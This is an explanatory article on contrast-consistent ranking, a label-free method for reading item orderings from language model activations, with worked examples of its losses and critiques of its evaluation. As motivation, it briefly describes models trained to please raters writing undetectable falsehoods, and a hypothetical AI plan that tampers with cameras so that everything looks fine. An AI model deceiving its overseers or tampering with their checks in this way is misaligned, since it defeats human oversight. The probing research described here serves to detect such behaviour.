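# Contrast-consistent ranking: finding orderings in language model activations without labels

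## The starting point: inconsistent answers and label-free probes

Contrast-consistent ranking (CCR) is a method for finding out how a language model orders a set of items, such as countries by size, without using correct answers. It takes the ordering from the numbers the model computes internally, not from the text it writes. Niklas Stoehr of ETH Zürich developed the method during an internship at Bloomberg, the financial data company, with four co-authors from Bloomberg. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues published *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* in September 2023 and presented it the following March in Malta at EACL, the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

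Stoehr and colleagues had two uses in mind for a language model's orderings. People can check them for gaps, outdated facts and biases before relying on the model. Once they trust it, they can have it rank new material, such as product reviews by how favourable they are. But the ordering a model gives when asked directly depends a good deal on how one asks.

### Asking for a ranking

A pair prompt asks the model a yes-or-no question about two items, such as "Is Canada more in terms of size than China?" A single-item prompt shows one item, as in "On a scale from 0 to 10, the size of Canada is", and the model supplies the number. A list prompt gives every item a letter and asks for the letters in order, as in "Order by size. Options: A Canada, B China, C Russia. The correct ordering is". Pair prompting requires the most prompts. Ranking eight countries takes 28 pair prompts, or 56 if each pair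 appears in both orders, compared with eight single-item prompts.

A model that answers freely may reply with a paragraph or leave out an item, so Stoehr and colleagues used constrained decoding. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, for how well it would continue the text. Constrained decoding compares only the logits of the permitted answers and picks the highest. The permitted answers are "Yes" and "No" for a pair, and 0 to 10 for a single item. For a list, the model picks one letter, the program adds that letter to the prompt and removes it from the options, and this repeats until no letters remain.

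That guarantees a usable answer, but it may be a poor one, because models tend to choose whichever permitted token was most frequent in their training text, whatever the question. Stoehr and colleagues calibrated the scores to correct for this. They averaged the "Yes" logit over all the pair prompts, did the same for "No", and subtracted each average from the matching scores. In an invented example, the averages are 5 for "Yes" and 3 for "No", and one pair scores 4.8 and 3.4. The raw scores favour "Yes", but after subtraction they are −0.2 and 0.4, so the answer is "No". The correction assumes that "Yes" and "No" are right about equally often, which holds exactly when every pair appears in both orders.

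List prompts also suffer from position bias, meaning that the order in which the options appear affects the resulting ranking. Stoehr and colleagues shuffled the options and repeated the prompt several times. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters the same 25 films or books in 20 different orders. They compared the resulting rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70, which means that two shuffles of the same list produced rankings that disagreed on roughly 15 to 21 per cent of all pairs.

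Larger models are less affected by this. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions to different positions. In the worst case, the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters changed by 57 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, the average change on English questions was under 5 points, and models that reason at length before answering were barely affected. Li, Li and colleagues did not test ranking, where a model can get many more positions wrong, but their results suggest that part of the problem Stoehr and colleagues faced in 2023 came from the models of the time.

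Taken together, a model's answers to pair prompts can contradict one another. The model may put A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no ordering fits all three answers. To turn pair answers into a ranking, Stoehr and colleagues gave an item one point for each comparison it won and broke ties by the logits. In a cycle of three, every item has one point, so the logits alone decide the order. The procedure always returns a ranking, even when the answers are inconsistent.

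Cycles are common enough to matter. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models judge which of two responses to an instruction was better, then checked the responses three at a time for cycles. Even after averaging over both orders of presentation, GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles in 4 to 8 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5-Turbo in 21 to 23 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that coin flips would give. Newer judges still produce them. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, the rate was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 for Llama-4 and 15.3 for Gemini-2.5. These are all judgements of quality, and cycles are probably rarer for something as definite as the area of a country.

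A model can give cyclic answers even if it has coherent orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's answers mix several orderings, each coherent by itself. Suppose a third of the answers follow the ordering A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A, and a third follow C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three.

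### Reading activations instead

Calibration, shuffling and counting wins all work on the model's final output, the scores for the next token. Before producing those scores, the model computes a vector, a long list of numbers, at each layer for every token it reads. These vectors are called activations, and they carry information that may not reach the answer.

A probe is a small model that extracts that information. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the sum measures how far along that direction an activation lies. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study what each layer of a network contributes, and found that they separated the classes better the deeper the layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov,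 2021) describes the standard method in language research, which is to train a classifier to predict some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the model's representations. This method needs labels, which are right answers that someone has already written down for a set of examples.

One reason to probe a model's activations instead of relying on its answers is that the answers depend on token frequencies, option order and the wording of the prompt, as well as on what the model has computed about the question. Another is that training can lead a model to give false answers. A model that learns to imitate human text will also imitate human mistakes, and one that learns to please human raters may write falsehoods that the raters cannot catch. Training a probe on human labels brings back some of these problems. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) point out in *CCS-Lib* that such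 a probe may pick up what the model represents people as believing, which is not always what the model itself has concluded.

The general problem is called eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a plan that tampers with the cameras so that everything looks fine. The model's internal state may represent the tampering, and the problem is to extract that information when nobody can check the answer.

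### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was an early practical attempt at this for yes-no questions, and CCR builds directly on it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) started from the observation that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and that few features other than truth obey this rule. If a direction in the activations obeys it across many questions, that direction may represent truth.

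CCS starts with two versions of each question, one with each answer, and no label for which is correct. Stoehr and colleagues use the example "Are elephants mammals? Yes" and "Are elephants mammals? No". The language model processes both versions, and CCS keeps the activations at the final token, usually from the last layer.

The two activations differ because one version is true and the other false, which is the difference of interest, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is much easier to detect. A probe that scored every "Yes" as 1 and every "No" as 0 would obey the negation rule perfectly without detecting which version was true. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, then do the same separately for the "No" activations. The two groups then have the same centre, so the last word alone no longer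 distinguishes them. This step relies on the questions having a reasonable mix of right answers. If "Yes" were the right answer to all of them, truth and the word "Yes" would coincide, and the subtraction would remove both. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets to avoid this.

Next comes the probe, σ(θᵀx + b). Here x is the normalised activation, θ holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that one can read it as the probability that the statement is true. Write p⁺ for the score of the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the score of the "No" version. Training adjusts θ and b, and leaves the language model alone, so as to make this loss small on average over all the questions:

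loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand part, the consistency term, is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The right-hand part, the confidence term, is small when at least one score is close to 0. Three pairs of scores show how the two terms work together.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |
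| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 1.13 |

If a probe gives "Yes" a score of 0.9 and "No" a score of 0.8, it rates both answers as true, and the loss is high. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but useless, and a probe with all its weights set to zero would give them for every question, so the confidence term penalizes them. The confidence term is not enough on its own, because a probe that gave 0 to every statement would satisfy it completely.

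The confidence term matters more than this account suggests. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed it from CCS on five datasets where the method normally works well. Accuracy fell from 87–100 per cent to 60–70 per cent, and did not recover when they ruled out the 0.5 solution by other means. They attribute this to the confidence term rewarding extreme scores, which steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. This helps when truth is what varies most, but it also supports the objection that CCS finds whatever is most salient.

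After training, the two scores for a question may not add up to exactly 1, so CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.9. The procedure doesn't justify reading that as a firm "Yes", because reversing the sign of every weight and of b changes each score p to 1 − p. The scores 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is still 0.01. Two probes that give opposite answers to every question can therefore fit equally well, so CCS sorts statements into two groups that contradict each other but does not determine which group is true.

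Burns and colleagues describe a way to identify the false pole without labels. If two statements land at opposite poles, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the pole where it lands must be the false one. This works only if the model evaluates conjunctions properly, and in their own tests Burns and colleagues instead scored both readings and kept the more accurate one. Later users have mostly done something similar. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, choose the sign that better separates true from false statements. The CCS detector in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for spotting fabricated answers, uses labels only for this decision. The choice takes one bit of supervision per dataset, but it means published accuracies for CCS are not quite label-free.

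With that allowance, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2 per cent across ten datasets and five models, against 67.2 per cent for calibrated answers from the same models and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. CCS also varied about half as much from one wording of the prompt to another, though on RoBERTa it did slightly worse than asking the model directly. The test that drew attention used a misleading prompt, in which Burns and colleagues put a string of absurd answers in front of each question. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8, so the probe seemed able to find the truth while the model was giving wrong answers. But correct answers in front of the question had much the same effect on the model, as Burns and colleagues note, so the prefix may have confused the model more than misled it.

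Laurito and colleagues published their software library for CCS in October 2025, with a rescaling step meant to deal with the sign ambiguity. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026), presented at AAAI, introduces a variant of CCS that checks whether a probe's scores stay coherent when a harmful statement is replaced with its harmless opposite.

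CCS appealed to Stoehr and colleagues because it trains on a collection of yes-no questions, and a pair prompt is already one. Burns and colleagues had found that a handful of questions could be enough, and a single list of eight countries yields 56.

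## How the ranking probe is trained

Stoehr and colleagues adapted CCS to rankings one change at a time. They first changed only the prompt, then changed the loss, and finally changed the form of the probe's output. Every version uses a linear probe of about the same size, trained without labels.

### Pair prompts with the CCS loss

The simplest version uses pair prompts as the questions for CCS. The language model reads "Is Canada more in terms of size than China?" once with "Yes" at the end and once with "No", and the probe is trained with the original CCS loss. Including every pair in both orders makes "Yes" and "No" correct equally often, which CCS needs.

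After training, each question gets a score, and the items are ranked by counting their wins, as in prompting. The appendix gives the score as ½[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)], but the first minus sign must be a misprint, because a perfectly consistent probe has p⁺ = 1 − p⁻ and would score every question 0. The CCS formula uses a plus sign instead, giving ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].

This version takes a lot of compute, because the number of texts the model processes grows with the square of the number of items, or O(N²). Each ordered pair of items has two endings, so eight items, which form 56 ordered pairs, need 112 texts, and twenty items need 760.

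It also treats every pair as a separate question. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1 for "Is Canada larger than China?" and the same scores for "Is China larger than Canada?" The loss is 0.01 for each question, as low as it would be if the two answers agreed. Because the loss doesn't connect the questions, it doesn't prevent cycles either.

### One prompt per item

To reduce the number of texts the model has to process, Stoehr and colleagues gave each item its own prompt, so eight items need only eight texts. Each prompt, such as "The size of Canada is", is followed by a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. The activation at the mask token reflects what the model has computed to fill the gap.

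Before training, Stoehr and colleagues normalise the activations within each list. For every position in the activation vector, they subtract the average over the list's items and divide by the standard deviation. The subtraction removes whatever the items have in common, including the effect of the shared words "The size of". The probe then gives each item n a score between 0 and 1, sₙ = σ(θᵀxₙ + b), and sorting the items by score gives the ranking.

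Stoehr and colleagues first put these scores into the unchanged CCS loss, with one item's score in place of p⁺ and another's in place of p⁻. The consistency term is then zero only if the two scores add up to 1. Two items can meet this condition and still be ranked, but three or more cannot. If the scores of A and B add up to 1, and those of A and C do too, then B and C have equal scores. Since the scores of B and C must also add up to 1, all three scores are 0.5.

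The confidence term pushes the scores in the opposite direction, so training ends in a compromise. For three items, the total loss is lowest at scores of about 0.71, 0.35 and 0.24. These scores give an order, but they break the rule that any two should add up to 1, since the lower two add up to only 0.59. The rule suits a statement and its negation because exactly one of them is true, but it doesn't suit a ranking of countries by size because two countries can both be large.

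### The margin and triplet losses

Stoehr and colleagues therefore turned to losses designed for ranking. The max-margin loss normally needs labels. If a label says that B belongs above A, the loss is max(0, s_A − s_B + m), which reaches zero once B scores at least m higher than A. The margin m is a fixed number, here 0.2. MarginCCR has no label, so it computes the loss for both possible orders and keeps the smaller:

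MarginCCR = min[max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m)]

This simplifies. One of the two expressions is always m plus the gap between the scores. The other is m minus the gap, or zero if the gap exceeds m, and it is never the larger one. So the formula is the same as

MarginCCR = max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|)

If two items score 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is 0.1, whichever item scores higher. If Russia scores 0.90, Canada 0.65, China 0.40 and India 0.10, the smallest gap is 0.25, so the loss is zero for every pair.

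The function σ never quite reaches 0 or 1, so at most five items can all be at least 0.2 apart, and longer lists always incur some loss. With ten items, a full ranking no longer has a lower loss than one with ties. If the scores run evenly from almost 0 to almost 1, the nine neighbouring pairs are each about 0.11 apart and the total loss is about 0.8. The total is also about 0.8 if the items share six evenly spaced scores, with four pairs of items tied.

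TripletCCR compares three items at a time. In the ordinary triplet loss, labels specify that one item, the anchor, should be closer to a "positive" item than to a "negative" one. Write d(C,A) for the distance |s_C − s_A| between the anchor C and an item A. Without labels, the loss again allows both possibilities:

TripletCCR = min[max(0, d(C,A) − d(C,B) + m), max(0, d(C,B) − d(C,A) + m)]

By the same reasoning as before, this equals

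TripletCCR = max(0, m − |d(C,A) − d(C,B)|)

The loss is zero if A and B differ by at least 0.2 in their distance from the anchor. In the example, with Canada as the anchor, Russia is 0.25 above and China 0.25 below. The distances are equal, so the loss is 0.2, the highest possible value, even though the order is clear. With China as the anchor, Canada is 0.25 away and India 0.30, which adds 0.15 to the loss. The other ten combinations of an anchor and two items have zero loss.

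Changing the scores to 0.90, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10 reduces the triplet loss to zero. The order is the same, but the countries now form two groups. The loss therefore favors uneven spacing, which has no obvious connection to ranking countries by size. No list of more than four items can satisfy it completely. TripletCCR still did best in the experiments. For these runs, Stoehr and colleagues added a term to stop the anchor and the nearer item from getting the same score, but they do not give its formula.

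### The ordinal regression loss

OrdRegCCR scores the whole list together. It adapts ordinal regression, which predicts a category from an ordered set, such as an age group. A common approach splits the prediction into yes-no questions about whether the rank is at least 1, at least 2, and so on. With four ranks, the answers for rank 3 are 1, 1, 1, 0, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

If each question has its own classifier, the answers may contradict one another, so that a person comes out as over 40 but not over 30. *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021) describes this weakness in an earlier neural-network method. The remedy that Stoehr and colleagues borrow is CORAL, short for consistent rank logits, from *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation* (2019). In CORAL, all the questions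 share one set of weights and differ only in a constant. For item n and question k, the score is

s(n,k) = σ(θᵀxₙ + b_k)

The constants b_k get smaller as k rises, so an item's score can only fall from one question to the next. They act as thresholds along a single direction. For four items, a perfect set of scores is:

| Item | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
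| Russia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| India | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With labels, one could train each score towards its correct 0 or 1. OrdRegCCR relies on the totals instead, because they are 4, 3, 2 and 1 whichever country holds which rank. With K ranks and K items, the paper gives the loss as

Σₖ [(K − (k − 1)) − Σₙ s(n,k)] + Σₙ Σₖ min[s(n,k), 1 − s(n,k)]

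The left-hand sum is the consistency term, which compares each column's total with its target. The right-hand sum is the confidence term, which is zero when every score is 0 or 1. Without it, the probe could give every item the scores 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The columns would add up correctly, but all four items would be tied. The confidence term adds 1 to the loss for each of these items.

The consistency term as printed is missing a square or an absolute value. Without one, a column total above its target lowers the loss. If every score were 1, each column would total 4, and the differences from the targets would be 0, −1, −2 and −3. The loss would be −6, lower than the 0 for the perfect scores in the table. With absolute values, the same scores would give a loss of 6. The omission is probably an error in the paper, not in the experiments.

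The paper also mixes two ways of counting thresholds. CORAL has K − 1 questions because it leaves out "at least 1", whose answer is always yes. Stoehr and colleagues print K questions but keep a formula that adds 1 to the number of scores above 0.5, which turns rank 3 into rank 4. Every rank shifts up by one, so the order doesn't change.

Stoehr and colleagues compute the thresholds for all the ranks from two trainable numbers, α and β, using a curve similar to the beta distribution. This way, the probe's size doesn't depend on the length of the list. Both α and β start at 1, which spaces the thresholds evenly. A running total keeps the thresholds in order, and subtracting their average centres them on zero.

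### Cost and settings

The main expense in all these methods is running the language model. Fitting a linear probe afterwards takes little computation, even for the triplet loss, where the number of comparisons grows with the cube of the number of items. For a list of eight items, the counts are:

| Method | Texts the model reads | Comparisons in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| CCS loss, pair prompts | 112 | 56 questions |
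| CCS loss, single-item prompts | 8 | 28 pairs |
| MarginCCR | 8 | 28 pairs |
| TripletCCR | 8 | 168 anchored triplets |
| OrdRegCCR | 8 | 8 items with 8 scores each |

Stoehr and colleagues trained every probe for 200 passes over the data with Adam, a standard optimiser, at its default settings. They normally trained a new probe for each list and then used it to rank that same list. This is legitimate because the probe never sees the correct order. But it left them no separate data for tuning, so they did not adjust the margin, the learning rate or how the probe's weights were initialised. Early trials suggested that tuning would improve the results.

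### Why the losses do not pick out one ordering

Only pair prompts can produce cycles. With single-item prompts, each item has one number, so if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. MarginCCR and TripletCCR therefore always give a consistent ranking, even with random weights. Stoehr and colleagues nevertheless say in their introduction that neither the pairwise nor the single-item losses rule out cycles, and they present OrdRegCCR as a remedy. OrdRegCCR actually adds a requirement that each rank has exactly one item.

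If every set of scores is consistent, consistency cannot help the probe find the right one. Stoehr and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but it follows from their formulas, because all three losses are the same for any reordering of the scores. If Russia and India swap scores in the example, so that India has 0.90 and Russia 0.10, the list still contains the same four scores and the same gaps, so the total margin loss is still zero. The triplet loss doesn't change either, because it covers every combination of three items. In OrdRegCCR, the swap exchanges two rows of the table without changing the column totals, so the loss stays the same.

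A linear probe can usually rank a short list of items in any order. Picture three items as points on a sheet of paper. If they lie on a straight line, the probe can rank them in only two ways, from one end or from the other. If they form a triangle, it can produce all six orders by changing its direction. Ten items in a space of many dimensions are like the triangle. The smaller models in the experiments, DeBERTa-base and GPT-2 small, have activations of 768 numbers, and the lists have at most about ten items. Unless the activations line up in some special way, the probe's weights can be chosen to give the items any scores, and therefore any order.

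A list of eight items has 40,320 possible orderings, and each can reach the same lowest loss. Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge one such ambiguity, that the probe cannot distinguish an ordering from its reverse. They count the two as the same answer, which still leaves 20,160 possible answers.

Training on several lists at once restricts the orderings the probe can produce only if the lists contain enough items in total. Stoehr and colleagues also trained this way, using three-quarters of the lists in each collection. Their 69 lists of facts, mostly from Wikipedia, contain about 640 items altogether, so the probe could still put every list in any order. Their 805 sets of five product reviews contain about 4,000 items, which is enough to restrict it.

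The ordering therefore depends on how the activations are arranged, on the starting weights and on the optimiser. When two scores are less than 0.2 apart, the margin loss pushes them further apart in the order they already have, so the starting order has some influence on the final one. But each training step changes weights that all the items share, and it tends to move the items most along directions in which their activations already differ a lot. The confidence term in CCS has a similar effect. When Schouten and Bloem trained a probe on film reviews using only that term, the probe's direction had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variation, where 1 would mean identical and a random direction would be close to 0.

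CCR can therefore find the correct order if the property being ranked is one of the main ways the items' activations differ. This is plausible, since the prompt is about size and the probe reads the activation where the answer belongs. But the activations of "Canada" and "China" may also differ because of continent, language or how often each name appears in text, and the loss does not favor size over these other differences.

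Pair prompts offer more protection here. The two versions of a question differ only in "Yes" or "No", so comparing them largely cancels out the names of the countries. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes almost all of the success of CCS to these pairs. Given the pairs, standard unsupervised methods do about as well as the CCS loss. Single-item prompts need much less computation, but they give up the pairs, which may have been the most important part of CCS.

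### Removing the random start

Later work has examined how much CCS results depend on the starting weights. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random sets of starting weights on each of nine datasets. Accuracy at the answer token hardly changed on five datasets, but it ranged from 49 to 90 per cent on SNLI, which concerns whether one sentence follows from another. The research group EleutherAI also found that CCS results varied widely between runs, and warned that it may take many attempts to get a good probe.

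Schouten and Bloem replaced the training with a calculation that has a single answer. Along a direction that represents truth, the activations of a statement and its negation should be opposite, so their sum should be close to zero. The sum is also close to zero along any direction in which the activations barely vary, which is uninformative. They therefore looked for the direction in which the sums vary least compared with the activations themselves. If X₊ and X₋ are tables with one normalised activation per row, for the two versions of each question, this means solving

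(X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊)v = λv

This is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves directly. Each solution is a direction v with a number λ, and the two versions are most clearly opposed along the direction with the most negative λ. On SNLI the method reached 82 per cent, slightly below the median of 86 per cent for CCS, but it gave the same result on every run. The sign of v is arbitrary, as in CCS.

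The other values of λ help to show whether the data contain more than one contrast. On COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, two directions stood out. The leading direction separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones and was little better than chance at identifying the correct answer. The second identified the correct answer 70 per cent of the time.

This calculation would work for the pair-prompt version of CCR, but single-item prompts have no opposite version to put in X₋. The nearest equivalent is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a list's activations vary most and ranks the items by their position on it. It needs no labels, margin or random start. Stoehr and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so their experiments cannot show how much the CCR losses add to what the arrangement of the activations already provides.

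## How the probe compared with prompting

Stoehr and colleagues compared CCR with prompting on the language models DeBERTa-base (100 million parameters), GPT-2 small (124 million) and MPT-7B (7 billion). The first two were small even for 2023. DeBERTa fills in a masked word from the text on both sides of it, while GPT-2 and MPT-7B predict the next word from the text before it.

### Datasets and scores

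The rankings came from six datasets. For the first three below, the model must have learned the order during training. For the other three, the prompt contains the information needed to rank the items.

| Dataset | What the model ranks | Lists | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthFacts | Adjectives by sentiment, numbers by size | 2 | 6 |
| ScalarAdj | Adjectives by intensity, such as "small" and "microscopic" | 38 | 4.5 on average |
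| WikiLists | Facts, such as planets by size or Shakespeare's plays by date | 69 | 10 at most |
| SynthContext | Colours by popularity and people by wealth, from a short text | 2 | 6 |
| Reviews | Reviews of the same product or company, by rating | 805 | 5 |
| EntSalience | People and organisations in a news passage, by importance | 362 | 7.5 on average |

The main charts average the scores over the datasets in each half of the table. If each dataset counts equally, as the caption suggests, the two lists in SynthFacts carry as much weight as the 69 in WikiLists. One of those two lists is the numbers 1, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000. A probe could order 14 of its 15 pairs correctly just by detecting how many digits each number has.

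Stoehr and colleagues scored each method on pair accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, and Kendall's tau, which compares whole rankings. For a ranking without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 75 per cent accuracy means a tau of 0.5. The two scores can diverge for pair prompts, because accuracy is then calculated from the separate answers, and tau from the ranking produced by counting wins. They ran every method five times and reported the average and the spread.

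To set an upper limit, the researchers trained probes of the same form with the correct order and tested them on the same list. A linear probe can put a list this short in almost any order, even if the activations are random, so they were wrong to reason that a probe with labels could not tell the items apart in that case. The upper limit therefore shows how closely training can fit a list, and it could be high for a model that knew nothing about the subject.

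### Results

CCR outperformed prompting on both small models. The gap was narrower on MPT-7B, and Stoehr and colleagues thought the larger model's better reasoning when prompted might explain this. TripletCCR was the best CCR method on all three models. Scores were lower overall when the information was in the prompt than when it had to come from the model's training, and DeBERTa's fell the most.

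List prompts gave worse rankings than pair prompts and, to the researchers' surprise, worse rankings than single-item prompts. Ranking items by their number of wins helped pair prompts, because an item can wrongly lose one comparison and still end up in the right place.

Stoehr and colleagues also plotted the scores that TripletCCR gave to a list of adjectives, and suggested that users could inspect the distances between items. But the triplet loss rewards uneven spacing, so a wide gap between two adjectives may come from the loss rather than a difference in meaning.

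Stoehr and colleagues made more modest claims in the 2024 version of the paper than in the 2023 version. In the 2023 abstract, they wrote that CCR outperformed prompting on the same model and was "on a par with prompting much larger language models". In the 2024 abstract, they dropped the comparison with larger models and wrote that, on the same model, CCR performs "better or, at least, on a par with prompting".

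The 2023 version used MPT-7B only as a prompting baseline for the two small models. In the final version, Stoehr and colleagues ran CCR on it too and found the narrower gap. They also expanded WikiLists from 14 lists to 69.

The prompting baseline could have been stronger. None of the three models was trained to follow instructions, and a prompt such as "Order by size" doesn't specify whether the largest or the smallest comes first. Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge that this ambiguity may confuse a model and lower the scores of single-item and list prompts. They present CCR's lower sensitivity to wording as an advantage, but adding "from largest to smallest" to the prompts might have closed part of the gap.

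### What a random ordering would score

CCR cannot tell the top of a ranking from the bottom, so Stoehr and colleagues reversed a predicted order whenever the reverse scored better. They point out that accuracy can then never fall below 50 per cent, and they describe a tau of 0 as the baseline for no correlation. But always keeping the better direction raises even random orderings well above 50 per cent accuracy and a tau of 0.

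Stoehr and colleagues do not calculate this chance level, but it can be found by counting when there are four items. These have 24 possible orders and form six pairs, and each pair in the wrong order lowers tau by one third.

| Pairs in the wrong order | Number of orders | Tau | Tau in the better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 6 | 2 | 1 or −1 | 1 |
| 1 or 5 | 6 | 0.67 or −0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 or 4 | 10 | 0.33 or −0.33 | 0.33 |
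| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If all 24 orders are equally likely, the average of the last column is

(2 × 1 + 6 × ⅔ + 10 × ⅓ + 6 × 0) / 24 = 0.39

For lists of four items, chance gives a pair accuracy of 69 per cent. For five items, it gives a tau of 0.33 and an accuracy of 66 per cent, and for ten items, about 0.20 and 60 per cent. The lists in ScalarAdj and Reviews have four or five items, so a method that gets two-thirds of the pairs right on them may be doing no better than guessing.

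The calculation assumes a separate choice of direction for each list. The paper's wording suggests this, since the rule is to reverse "the predicted order" if that helps. Training a new probe for each list also makes separate choices necessary, because nothing links the direction of one probe to that of the next. CCS needs one such choice for a whole dataset of questions, but separate probes for the Reviews lists need 805. The choice may be easy in practice, since anyone who knows that Russia is larger than India can tell which way a ranking of countries should go. It would be harder for a list the user knows nothing about.

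Stoehr and colleagues describe their whole evaluation as ignoring whether a ranking is reversed, so prompting presumably got the same allowance as CCR. This makes the comparison between CCR and single-item prompts fair in that both are scored the same way, but it gives prompting no credit for putting the right item at the top rather than the bottom.

Pair accuracy also has a lower chance level for pair prompts. If a model flipped a coin for each of the 12 questions about four items, its average accuracy in the better direction would be 61 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for a random ranking. This is because random answers to separate questions are rarely as consistent with each other as the pairs in a single ranking. Part of any lead single-item CCR has over pair prompts in pair accuracy could therefore come from the scoring.

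Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to read probe scores that accounts for such differences. Garg sets a floor and a ceiling for each task and calculates how much of the distance between them the probe covers. Garg applies this to a different score, but the same arithmetic works for tau, with chance as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. For four items, where chance is 0.39, a tau of 0.6 covers (0.6 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or 34 per cent, of the distance. For ten items, it covers 50 per cent.

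Garg's floor, the score that simple features of the input can achieve, is stricter than chance. For the numbers in SynthFacts, one such feature would be the number of digits, and for countries, it might be how often each name appears in text. When Garg compared four influential probing results with a floor computed from the text alone, some held up, but the text largely explained others. Stoehr and colleagues did not include such a floor. Even testing an untrained probe with random weights would have shown how much of CCR's score came from training.

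### Lists the probe had not seen

Stoehr and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on some lists could rank others. They divided each dataset into four parts, trained on three and tested on the fourth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. This is a harder test, because the probe can't be fitted to the list it ranks. They hypothesized that the activations might contain a universal ranking direction, along which items are ordered whatever the criterion.

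The probes carried over to new lists, particularly in ScalarAdj, where every list ranks adjectives by intensity, and Reviews, where every list ranks reviews by rating. WikiLists mixes populations, depths of lakes and dates of operas. The results are therefore evidence of one direction in the activations for intensity and another for favourable reviews, but weaker evidence of a single direction that covers all rankings.

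CCR performed almost as well as probes trained with labels in this test, especially on datasets with few lists. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that CCR is less prone to overfitting, meaning it picks up fewer accidental features of the training lists. The gap would also be small if neither kind of probe had learned much from so few lists.

If one shared direction ranks every list, it should put the top item at the same end each time, so the sign could be chosen once for all the test lists. Under this stricter test, random orderings would average a tau close to 0. Stoehr and colleagues do not report this test.

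Later research gives some reason to doubt a universal direction. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) used labels to train separate linear probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B's representations of the digits 0 to 9, the months of the year and adjectives of size. The directions of any two probes were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.2 in absolute value.

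This evidence is limited because ten digits or twelve months are very few points in a space of more than a thousand dimensions. Each direction is therefore poorly determined, and two directions could look unrelated even if they had something in common. Singh also gave the model each word by itself, and including a question about size in the prompt might bring the representations closer together.

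In the same experiment, the direction of greatest variation among the digits mainly separated 0 from the rest. The numerical order appeared along the direction of second-greatest variation, where position correlated with rank at about 0.81. A probe trained without labels that followed the greatest variation would have found the difference between 0 and the other digits rather than their order.

The order can also be the main thing that varies in the activations. Singh trained very small models from scratch on comparisons between neighbouring items in a hidden order. In the successful runs, the items settled along a line, and with 15 items, their positions on the line correlated at 0.96 with their true ranks. CCR would probably work well on activations like these.

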